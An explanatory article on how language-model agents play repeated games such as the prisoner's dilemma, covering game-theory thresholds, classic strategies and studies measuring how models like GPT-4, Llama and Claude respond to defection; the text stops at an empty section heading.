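# How language-model agents respond to the record of past rounds in repeated games

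## How a model without memory plays a repeated game

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, and each can react to what the others did before. Economists and biologists use such games to study cooperation, because players who will meet again have a reason to treat each other well. In recent years researchers have used large language models as players. A large language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. Unlike a human player, the model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the experimenter's software has to write a record of the earlier rounds into the prompt.

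### One round, step by step

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had three OpenAI models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) play ten-round games against one another. Their software described the payoff table in plain sentences. In each round, it sent both models a prompt containing these rules, the record of past rounds and a question about the next move. Each model answered with a single token (a word or piece of a word) that named its choice. The software then calculated the points and added the round to both records. The models' weights (the numbers set by training) did not change during play, so a model could learn about its opponent only from the prompt.

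In the fourth round of a game that uses the wording from *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), the prompt first explains that there is another agent, that the options are L and R, and how many points each pair of choices earns. It leaves out the words "cooperate" and "defect" because they might influence the answer. Three entries follow, giving both players' choices and scores in each past round. The last lines give the round number and ask for L or R without explanation. Suppose the model answers L, and the other model, given the same prompt with "you" and "the other agent" swapped, answers R. The software gives the first player zero points and the second five, then adds the result to each player's record as a fourth entry, which is included in the prompt for round five.

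Experiments differ in how they show the model past rounds. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, passed the earlier rounds to the model as chat messages. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, wrote each round as a line such as "R1: You=A0, P2=A1 → 2.0" and showed only the most recent rounds, from none to 80 depending on the condition. The number of rounds shown is the history length. Some experiments replace the full transcript with a summary.

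If the history length is two, the agent cannot see a betrayal from three rounds ago. If it is zero, every round is in effect a first meeting, even when the game is set to last many rounds. Liu and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B, a small model from Google, cooperated in 2.7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when they showed it no history, and in every round when they showed it some history.

The agent also loses its reasons for earlier moves. Liu and colleagues asked their models to write up to 500 words of reasoning before each move, but the record held only moves and payoffs. An agent might decide in round six to defect once as a test and then return to cooperating. In round seven, it would see the defection in the record but not the plan. It could guess at its motive, as an outsider could, or ignore the defection. It would know the plan only if the experimenter copied the reasoning into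 the next prompt.

Game theorists often study execution errors, where a player intends one move but another takes effect, and these raise the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes strategies in which a player who has defected by mistake makes up for it by cooperating more in later rounds. A language-model agent can follow such a strategy only if the record marks which of its defections were mistakes.

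### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Experiments on language models often use the payoffs from political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of around 1980. If both players cooperate, each gets the reward R = 3. If both defect, each gets the punishment P = 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation T = 5 and the cooperator gets the "sucker's payoff" S = 0. The four outcomes are written CC, DD, DC and CD, with the agent's own move first.

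Defection earns a player more in a single round whatever the other player does, with 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. The ranking T > R > P > S produces this conflict. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note that researchers often add a second requirement, 2R > T + S, so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. This game meets that requirement, since 6 is more than 5. Over ten rounds, steady cooperation earns each player 30 points, turn-taking 25 and steady defection 10.

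The linear public-goods game extends the conflict to groups. Each of *n* players receives an endowment and either contributes it to a common pool or keeps it. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor *r* and divides it equally among all players, including those who kept their endowment. This creates a dilemma when *r* is greater than 1 but smaller than *n*, because each point contributed raises the group's total but returns less than a point to the contributor. Liu and colleagues used three players, an endowment of 1 and a factor of 1.5. If all three contribute, each gets 1.5. If one keeps the point, that player ends with 2 and the two contributors with 1 each. If nobody contributes, everyone has 1. A player who free-rides while the other two contribute finishes one point ahead of them, but gains only half a point over contributing because the pool is smaller.

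Reciprocity is harder to target in this game than in a two-player game, because a player who stops contributing in order to punish a free-rider hurts the other contributor just as much.

In a commons game, the players share a resource that renews itself, and what they take today affects how much there is tomorrow. The best-known version for language models is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues built for *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses it, with groups of three and five agents. In GovSim's fishing scenario, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents decide privately how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good.

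With five agents and a full lake, each can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left double back to 100. If each takes 15 instead, only 25 tons remain. These double to 50, and the safe catch for the next month drops from 10 tons each to 5. If the agents then return to 10 tons each, they empty the lake. Resuming the earlier cooperative behaviour therefore does not always repair the damage from overfishing. In this game, past rounds affect the agents through the size of the stock as well as through the record.

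### Why repetition can sustain cooperation

Players have a reason to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that they lack in a single game, because the other player can respond in later rounds. The strength of that reason depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. (Some papers give the chance of stopping, 1 − δ, instead.) The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds when δ is 0.5, twenty when it is 0.95 and a hundred when it is 0.99.

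Suppose the other player uses grim trigger: cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever. An agent that always cooperates expects R now, R with probability δ in the next round, R with probability δ² in the round after that, and so on. The sum is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets T once. From then on the other player defects in every round, and the best answer to that is to defect too, for P each time. The total is

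T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation does at least as well when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold continuation probability is 2/4, or 0.5. At a continuation probability of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. At 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 points and defection about 5.3. The comparison is the same in every round before the first defection, so an agent with no reason to defect in the first round has no reason to do so until someone else defects.

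The formula also applies to the public-goods game if all players permanently stop contributing once one of them free-rides. For the three-player version above, the threshold is (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1), again 0.5. Liu and colleagues told their agents that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, which is far above the threshold in both games, so a short horizon does not explain any breakdown of cooperation in their experiments.

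When the condition holds, cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium, whatever the continuation probability, and people do not reliably choose the better of the two. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an economics paper on people who play against robots, notes that a significant proportion of subjects always defect even where grim trigger could be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with human players and found that experience matters a great deal. For one set of payoffs, their estimates imply that increasing the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 raises first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a person's first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. A language model that starts a new match with an empty record has whatever it learned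 about such games from its training text, but no practice from earlier matches.

A known last round removes the incentive to cooperate. In round ten of ten, no future rounds remain, so defecting gives the higher payoff whatever happened before. Both players can foresee this in round nine, and since cooperating then won't prevent the other from defecting in round ten, both defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, extends back to round one. It also applies when both players know only the maximum number of rounds. Liu and colleagues stopped their games after at most 500 rounds, but the prompt gave only the 99% figure, not the limit.

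The argument needs strong assumptions: each player must be rational, believe the other is too, and keep believing it after a long run of cooperation that the theory rules out. In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people behave much the same in long games of fixed and of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. Pal and colleagues tested five models, with every pairing playing ten rounds and the number of rounds announced. GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games and in no earlier round. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated to the end. By cooperating in round ten, those four gave up two points, which no belief about the opponent can justify if the goal is to collect points.

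The announced length also affects how to interpret an agent's defection. Akata and colleagues used games of known length, so an agent that never cooperated again after a defection was following the textbook solution, even if it seemed unforgiving.

### The classic strategies

Grim trigger is one of a family of simple rules that need only the last round. Such a memory-one strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one after each possible outcome. Three others recur in the literature:

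- Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.
- Generous tit-for-tat does the same but lets some defections pass.
- Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0.

The table gives their probabilities for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. All four cooperate in the first round. The sixth column gives the lowest probability of another round at which defecting first against the strategy no longer raises a player's total payoff. The last column shows how two copies of the strategy play after one of them defects by accident.

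| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | Continuation probability needed | After one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Both defect for ever |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | They take turns defecting |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | They take turns defecting until one lets it pass |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation |

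An agent with a history length of one can play grim trigger, even though the defection it reacts to may be hundreds of rounds back, because its own moves preserve the information. After the first breach the agent defects, so the last outcome from then on is DC or DD, and both call for defection. This fails if an accident turns one of the agent's defections into cooperation while the other player is also cooperating. The last outcome is then CC, so the agent goes back to cooperating, whereas an agent that sees the full record would still find the old defection there.

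The last two columns show a trade-off. Tit-for-tat punishes a single defection with a single defection. The offender gains 2 points now and, on returning to cooperation, loses 3 in the next round, so the punishment deters defection only if that round is at least two-thirds likely to happen. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the offender loses only 2 points in the next round, so defecting stays slightly profitable in any game that might end. However, win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from accidents, which tit-for-tat handles badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in a long game between two copies of tit-for-tat, even a small error rate lowers the average payoff to that of random play, (R + P + S + T)/4, which here is 2.25 points a round instead of 3.

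Generous tit-for-tat sits at the limit of what a player can afford to forgive. If it lets one defection in three pass, an offender gains 2 points now and can expect to lose two-thirds of 3, again 2, in the next round. Any more generosity and the occasional defection would pay even in an endless game. The general formula for the share is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), which for these payoffs means the smaller of 1/3 and 1/2. (The encyclopedia prints 25% for this case, which does not follow from the formula it gives.)

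### Three things to measure

The simplest result an experiment can report is the overall cooperation rate, the share of all moves that are C. This rate gives little evidence of why the agents cooperated. For example, two agents might each play ten rounds against an opponent that follows a fixed script and defects in every third round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
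| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Agent A | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |
| Agent B | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C |

Both agents cooperate in seven of ten rounds and score 27 points. Agent A plays tit-for-tat. The opponent exploits it three times, and it defects only in the round after each. The opponent also exploits Agent B three times, but B cooperates in the next round each time and defects only after rounds in which both players cooperated.

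Seeing the difference requires sorting the moves by the outcome of the previous round, which gives the four memory-one probabilities. The one most directly related to forgiveness is P(C|CD), the chance of cooperating right after being the only one to cooperate. It is 0 for agent A and 1 for agent B. Singh and colleagues use a broader definition, counting an opponent's defection as forgiven whenever the player cooperates in the next round, whether the outcome was CD or DD. Win-stay, lose-shift never cooperates after CD and always does after DD, so it can look forgiving on their measure and unforgiving on P(C|CD).

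Even P(C|CD) covers only the first move after a breach. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both score 0 on it, although they behave very differently afterward. Distinguishing them requires measuring whether cooperation returns and after how many rounds. Akata and colleagues built a suitable opponent, which defects in the first round and cooperates in every round after that. Against it, tit-for-tat defects once and then cooperates for the rest of the game, while grim trigger never cooperates again. Win-stay, lose-shift never cooperates again either, because defecting against a steady cooperator earns 5 points a round, which counts as a win. Yet two copies of win-stay, lose-shift recover from a breach almost immediately. Recovery depends on the partner as much as on the agent, so a recovery figure is hard to interpret without a description of the opponent.

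These responses are hard to measure in self-play, where a model plays a copy of itself, or between models that cooperate with each other. When Pal and colleagues announced a game of "at least" ten rounds, all five models cooperated in every round against every partner. Their cooperation rates were therefore identical, and P(C|CD) was undefined because no model had defected. But an agent without memory cannot distinguish a real record from an invented one, so in a separate experiment the researchers wrote a single invented past round into the prompt and asked for the next move. They presented the outcome CD to each model 50 times. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 13 times, and the other four models never did.

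## Two early experiments: an unforgiving GPT-4 and a lenient Llama

Two of the first detailed studies of language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma found opposite responses to defection. In a study by Akata and colleagues, posted in 2023 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that had defected once. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found that Meta's Llama 2 mostly kept cooperating with opponents that defected in up to about 30% of rounds. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, but later work still builds on these studies. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used the prompt structure from Akata and colleagues and found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5% of its opponents' defections.

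### One defection, then steady cooperation

The final version of the study by Akata and colleagues covers five models: GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The prompt specified ten rounds and labeled the options F and J. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator got 10, and the cooperator got 0.

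Besides playing one another, the models played three opponents with fixed strategies. One always cooperated, one always defected, and the third, the one-time defector, defected in round one and then cooperated whatever the model did.

GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and earned nothing. It defected in round two, while the opponent cooperated, and in every round after that. It finished with 90 points to the opponent's 10. The table shows how many times each model defected in ten rounds against each script, with the model's points in brackets.

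| Model | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent defects once | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 (80) | 9 (90) | 9 (45) |
| text-davinci-003 | 9 (98) | 1 (74) | 4 (20) |
| Claude 2 | 9 (98) | 8 (88) | 8 (40) |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 (80) | 0 (72) | 0 (0) |
| Llama 2 | 0 (80) | 0 (72) | 0 (0) |

Grim trigger would produce exactly the GPT-4 row. Win-stay, lose-shift would match the first two entries but not the last. It goes back to cooperating after each round of mutual defection, so it would defect only five times against a steady defector.

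However, GPT-4 did not follow grim trigger against every opponent. In one of its games with Claude 2, it defected seven times and earned 43 points. That score is possible only if both models cooperated in one round, both defected in seven, and Claude 2 defected while GPT-4 cooperated in the other two. GPT-4 must therefore have cooperated at least once after Claude 2 had already defected. It never forgave the one-time defector, but "never forgives" is too strong as a general description of the model.

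The last two rows may reflect models that always choose the same option, rather than limitless forgiveness. Such a model scores 1 on P(C|CD) if that option happens to be cooperation, regardless of what happened in past rounds. Akata and colleagues also ran a coordination game, in which two players earn points only by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. In that game too, text-davinci-002 and Llama 2 made the same choice in every round against every partner. The researchers had already dropped smaller versions of Llama 2 because these picked the first-listed option more than 95% of the time.

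### Was it a mistake to keep defecting?

The table compares three ways of playing the nine rounds that remained after the opponent defected in round one. The last column is for a different, hypothetical opponent that also defects in round one but then plays tit-for-tat.

| Agent's moves in rounds 2–10 | Agent's points | Opponent's points | Agent's points if the opponent played tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
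| Defects every time | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 74 | 64 | 66 |
| Cooperates every time | 72 | 72 | 72 |

Refusing to forgive this opponent made sense for an agent trying to maximize its own points. Each defection earned 10 points instead of 8 and the opponent never reacted, so nine defections earned 18 extra points. The gain would have been larger in a longer game or one with an uncertain end. But the other player did worse, and together the two earned 90 points over those rounds instead of a possible 144. The basic prompt gave GPT-4 no goal, so it is unclear whether it should have aimed to maximize its own total or the joint one.

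Permanent defection is also the standard game-theoretic solution when the number of rounds is known, but GPT-4 does not seem to have defected because of backward induction, since it cooperated in round ten, the last round, with the steady cooperator and with a copy of itself. In further checks, it did not change its play in the final round or when the researchers varied the continuation probability.

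The test cannot show whether GPT-4 held a grudge or was exploiting an opponent that kept cooperating regardless, because either would lead it to defect in all nine remaining rounds. Only its decision in round two came right after it had been exploited (CD). The other eight came after rounds in which it had exploited a cooperator (DC). In memory-one terms, most of the evidence for an unforgiving GPT-4 is therefore about P(C|DC), the probability that it cooperates after exploiting its opponent. Only one decision bears on P(C|CD), the probability that it cooperates after being exploited.

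Against the steady cooperator, GPT-4 earned 80 points, though it could have earned 100 by defecting throughout. It could have gained by exploiting a cooperative opponent in both games but did so only after the opponent had defected, so a general tendency to exploit does not explain its play. GPT-4 may have held a grudge, or the opponent's defection may simply have prompted it to try defecting. After round two, it had received 0 points for cooperating and 10 for defecting, so an agent that repeats whichever choice has earned the most would keep defecting without forming any view of the opponent.

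An opponent that returned to cooperation and then played tit-for-tat would separate these cases better. Against it, defecting for nine rounds earns 50 points and cooperating for nine rounds earns 72. An agent playing for points would have reason to return to cooperation once it saw the opponent retaliate, while an agent with a grudge would keep defecting even if it earned 22 points fewer.

### Changing the prompt

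Akata and colleagues first checked whether the wording had caused the result. They shuffled the order of the options, changed the letters, and expressed the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. They also tried two cover stories, an explicit goal, longer games and payoffs described in words. They concluded that no particular feature of the prompt explained GPT-4's unforgiving play. In the tests that combined different letters and units, both players cooperated in at most one round in ten, except in two combinations that used coins.

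The researchers then told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, as an agent trying to maximize its points would, which earns 95 points, the most possible against this opponent. Its first defection could not have been retaliation because the other player had not yet defected, although the prompt had warned GPT-4 that a defection was coming.

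By contrast, GPT-4 started cooperating again after the defection when the prompt mentioned that the other player can make mistakes. The hint came from research on human players, who forgive more readily when they know that some defections are accidents. It didn't change the payoffs, so each time GPT-4 cooperated again with this opponent, it scored two points less than it would have by defecting. Pure exploitation, or a habit of repeating whichever move had scored best, doesn't easily explain that. The result fits better with the view that GPT-4's response depended on what the prompt implied about the first defection. But the experiment can't rule out that the sentence about mistakes worked like an instruction to be lenient.

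In the coordination game, GPT-4 faced a partner that alternated between the two options. By round five GPT-4 could predict the alternation correctly, yet it kept choosing its own preferred option. The researchers then prompted it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought, and it began alternating too.

Akata and colleagues tested this prompt in prisoner's dilemma games against people. Each of 195 participants played ten rounds against either the ordinary GPT-4 or a version that first predicted the other player's move. Joint cooperation was slightly higher with the predicting version, but participants' scores did not differ detectably. The extra cooperation may have come from either side, since people react to how they are treated. There is also no reason to expect better predictions to produce forgiveness in the single-defection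 test, because an agent that correctly predicts cooperation from that opponent still earns more by defecting.

### Random opponents over a hundred rounds

Fontana and colleagues thought earlier experiments were too short for a model to work out how its opponent played, and that researchers had taken for granted that the models understood the game. They tested Llama 2, its successor Llama 3 (both with 70 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in games of 100 rounds, and played each game 100 times. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt named the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", gave the number of rounds, and set the goal of scoring as many points as possible in the long run. The model answered with a move and a reason for it.

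Before the main experiment, the researchers tested whether the models understood the prompt. In three games against an opponent that chose at random, they asked questions after every round about the rules (the lowest payoff a player can get), the sequence of play (the move a player made in round five) and the current state of the game (a player's total so far). Accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%. Llama 2 had done badly on totals with an earlier prompt that left it to add up the rounds itself, but became nearly perfect once the researchers wrote the totals into the record. The quiz shows that the models could read the record, but not that they used it when choosing a move. This distinction matters because GPT-4 made correct predictions in the coordination game but did not act on them.

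The researchers then varied the history length, using an opponent that always defects. With the full record in the prompt, Llama 2 began defecting after about 5 to 10 rounds, then gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. It kept defecting when the prompt included only the last ten rounds. History length made little difference to how Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played. Fontana and colleagues used ten rounds in all later experiments, since defection is the only sensible reply to a constant defector. This choice matters for the main result because they measured Llama 2's leniency with the history length that made it less lenient.

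In the main experiment, the opponent cooperated in each round with a fixed probability and ignored what the model did. The researchers varied that probability from 0 to 1, and the three models responded quite differently:

- Llama 2 hardly cooperated at all while the opponent defected in 60% of rounds or more. It switched to mostly cooperating at a defection rate of between 30% and 40%.
- GPT-3.5 had no sharp turning point. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds against opponents that usually defected, cooperated more as they became friendlier, and fell short of full cooperation even when they never defected.
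- Llama 3 cooperated almost always with an opponent that never defected, and in fewer than 30% of rounds with every other opponent.

Llama 3's low cooperation rate is what grim trigger would produce. If an opponent defects in one round out of ten, its first defection comes on average in round ten, so a grim-trigger player cooperates in only about 10 of the 100 rounds. Fontana and colleagues also compared the models' sequences of moves statistically with a set of classic strategies. Grim trigger was the best match for Llama 3 at every level of opponent cooperation. It was also the best match for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 against opponents that cooperated in up to about 60% of rounds. Against more cooperative opponents, their play looked more like always cooperating.

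Fontana and colleagues score forgiveness by comparing how many defections the model forgave by cooperating again with how many times it kept defecting after the opponent had gone back to cooperating. They call the second count penalties. In the version they published in 2025, they describe Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 rarely forgave any opponent that defected at all.

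Leniency could only lower Llama 2's expected score. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p* regardless of the model's moves, cooperating earns an average of 3*p* points a round, and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting therefore earns 1 + *p* more, an advantage that grows as the opponent cooperates more often. At *p* = 0.7, near the point where Llama 2 became cooperative, cooperating earns 2.1 points a round and defecting earns 3.8. Cooperating for 100 rounds would give up an average of 170 points, although the prompt asked for the highest total. By that standard, Llama 2 made an error that GPT-4 did not make in the other study.

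The title's claim that the models are nicer than humans has less support than the comparison among models. Fontana and colleagues tested no human players and relied on published experiments in which people played one another. People in those experiments could win back a partner's cooperation by forgiving, but the models could not, because their opponents played at random.

### How far the two studies disagree

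Almost everything about the designs differs.

| | Akata and colleagues | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Defects in round one only | Defects at random throughout |
| Rounds | 10 | 100 |
| Record | All earlier rounds | Last 10 rounds, plus totals |
| Options | F and J | "Cooperate" and "Defect" |
| Stated goal | None in the basic prompt | Most points in the long run |
| Answer | One token | A move and a reason |
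| Sign of forgiveness | Any return to cooperation | Forgiven defections compared with penalties |

The choice of model probably explains most of the apparent conflict between the two papers. Llama 3 behaved in Fontana and colleagues' study much as GPT-4 did in Akata and colleagues'. Both models cooperated with a player that never defected and started defecting against one that did. Llama 2, the only model in both studies, was lenient in both.

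Whether a strategy counts as forgiving also depends on the definition, especially for strategies between the extremes. Tit-for-tat scores 0 on P(C|CD), but Fontana and colleagues count it as forgiving because it cooperates again once the opponent does. It would also pass the test used by Akata and colleagues, who looked for any return to cooperation. In their data, text-davinci-003 comes closest, with one defection and eight rounds of mutual cooperation after the breach. But it also defected nine times against the player that never defected, so its return to cooperation is weak evidence that it is forgiving. GPT-4's play against the one-time defector counts as unforgiving under all three definitions.

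Against an opponent that always defects, Llama 2 cooperated in all ten rounds in Akata and colleagues' experiment but switched to defection within about ten rounds in Fontana and colleagues' experiment. Fontana and colleagues named the moves, stated a goal and asked the model for reasons, each of which could have made it more responsive to the record. So could the higher temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's answers, which was 0 in the first study and 0.7 in the second. Because all of these changed at once, the two experiments cannot isolate the cause.

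## Strategies elicited from five models, outcome by outcome

In the test with the one-time defector, only one of GPT-4's decisions immediately followed CD. Pal and colleagues avoided this shortage of evidence by writing invented past rounds into their prompts. They presented each of the four possible outcomes 50 times to each of their five models, and also asked each model 50 times for a first move. The resulting frequencies are estimates of each model's opening move and its four memory-one probabilities.

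### Why ask instead of watching matches

Matches between models that always cooperate never produce CD, DC or DD, so they give no evidence of how the models respond to those outcomes. Less cooperative opponents would produce them, but unevenly. For example, a model that never defects first reaches DC only after its partner has defected. Asking the model about each outcome separately gives the same amount of evidence on all of them. The answers can also be used to calculate how the model would do against new opponents, as long as it keeps answering the same way.

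The table gives the share of answers in which each model cooperated, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Nearest classic strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-stay, lose-shift (loosely) |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Grim trigger |
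| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat (loosely) |

Forgiver, also known as "firm but fair", defects only after CD, so its P(C|CD) is 0, as it is for four of the five models. The models differ mainly in what they do after defecting, whether alone (DC) or with the other player (DD).

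Some of the labels fit only loosely. Gemini cooperated with probability 0.42 after mutual defection (DD), with an interval of 0.29 to 0.56, which lies between the 0 of grim trigger and the 1 of win-stay, lose-shift. When the researchers measured 0.42 again in another condition, they classified the strategy as close to grim trigger. Llama cooperated about twice as often after mutual defection as after being exploited, whereas generous tit-for-tat cooperates equally often after both.

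### After one accidental defection

Suppose two copies of the same strategy are cooperating, and an execution error turns the first player's move into a defection. The table shows what follows, with the first player's move written first.

| Round | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accident) | DC | DC | DC |
| 2 | DD | DD | CD |
| 3 | DD | CC | DC |
| 4 | DD | CC | CD |
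| 5 | DD | CC | DC |

With grim trigger, neither player cooperates again. With win-stay, lose-shift, the first player repeats the defection because it earned 5 points, and the second switches to defection because cooperating earned 0. Both then get 1 point, so they switch back to cooperation in round three.

With Forgiver, the first player returns to cooperating in round two just as the second retaliates. The second player then cooperates while the first retaliates, and they keep alternating. Each averages 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation but much more than the 1 from mutual defection.

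A second accident by either player ends the alternation. If it turns a defection into cooperation, both players have cooperated and keep cooperating. If it turns cooperation into a defection, both have defected, and Forgiver cooperates after DD. Two copies of tit-for-tat would get stuck in mutual defection here. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the second accident takes about 50 rounds to occur.

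Gemini's strategy involves chance, so its recovery time is an average. The accident almost always leads to mutual defection, because Gemini never cooperates after CD and rarely does after DC. After mutual defection, each copy cooperates 42% of the time. Both cooperate 17.6% of the time (0.42²), which restores cooperation, and neither does 33.6% of the time. In the remaining 48.7% of cases, only one cooperates, and the pair nearly always returns to mutual defection.

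Let *U* be the average number of rounds to mutual cooperation after a round in which only one player defected, and *M* the average number after a round in which both did. Then

U = 1 + 0.98M + 0.02U

M = 1 + 0.336M + 0.487U

The solution is about 8.5 rounds for *M* and 9.5 for *U*, so two copies of Gemini would need nine or ten rounds to repair one accident, compared with two for pure win-stay, lose-shift. Given the statistical margin for the 0.42, the repair could take anywhere from 6 to 18 rounds.

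The same calculation gives 3.2 rounds for GPT-5 and 3.9 for Llama. Claude and GPT-4o would not recover without another accident. P(C|CD) is therefore a poor guide to recovery in self-play, since it is 0 for Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Claude always cooperates after exploiting its partner, so its two copies take turns defecting. GPT-5's copies return to mutual cooperation because the one that has just exploited the other defects again 46% of the time. The exploited copy defects too, and both cooperate in the next round.

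### A stated chance of ending, and higher costs

The basic prompt said only that the interaction lasted "several rounds". Pal and colleagues then added one sentence giving the probability that the game ends after each round. The table shows the answers that changed, arranged by the corresponding probability that the game continues.

| Model and situation | Not stated | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
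| Gemini, first round | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gemini, after DD | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, after DD | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, after DC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5, after DD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Llama, after CD | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama, after DC | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama, after DD | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

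Gemini also cooperated slightly less after CC, at 0.88, when the continuation probability was 0.5. The paper's supplement has two conflicting sets of counts for Gemini and GPT-4o. The figures here come from the set that the researchers used to calculate strategies, but the fluctuations in GPT-4o's figures deserve little weight.

Theory predicts less tolerance as the future gets shorter, and Gemini and GPT-5 broadly follow that pattern. Llama switched from lenient play to grim trigger when the prompt gave a 1% chance of ending, and it stayed that way. With this one-sentence change, Llama's copies went from repairing an accident in about four rounds to never repairing it. Incentives don't explain the switch, because a game with a 1% chance of ending after each round lasts 100 rounds on average, probably more than "several rounds" suggests. The sentence may have made the prompt look more like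 a textbook description of a repeated game, where grim trigger is a standard example, but the experiment did not test this.

Claude used Forgiver at every continuation probability, which leaves it open to exploitation. Against an opponent that always defects, Forgiver alternates between cooperating and defecting. The opponent earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. If the game might end, defecting earns more because the 5 comes first. At a continuation probability of 0.5, a constant defector expects 7.3 points and a cooperator 6, so Claude's strategy is an equilibrium only in an endless game. Llama's grim trigger remains an equilibrium at all four probabilities, though only barely at 0.5.

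Another set of prompts varied the number of points, *x*, that a player gave up by cooperating, from 0 to 10. Cooperating always gave the other player 10 points. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this game if the continuation probability is at least *x*/10. As *x* rose, GPT-4o moved from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger. GPT-5 cooperated less and less after DC and DD, and Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 100% at *x* = 0 to 10% at *x* = 9. Llama's forgiveness, P(C|CD), followed no clear trend. It was 0.26 at *x* = 2, 0.60 at *x* = 3 and 0.10 at *x* = 5.

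Claude played Forgiver at every cost from 0 to 9. At a cost *x* above 5, this is a mistake even in an endless game, because always defecting against Forgiver averages 5 + *x* points a round, more than the 10 from cooperating. At a cost of 10, mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual defection, yet Claude, GPT-4o and Llama opened with cooperation in all 50 answers.

### One added sentence

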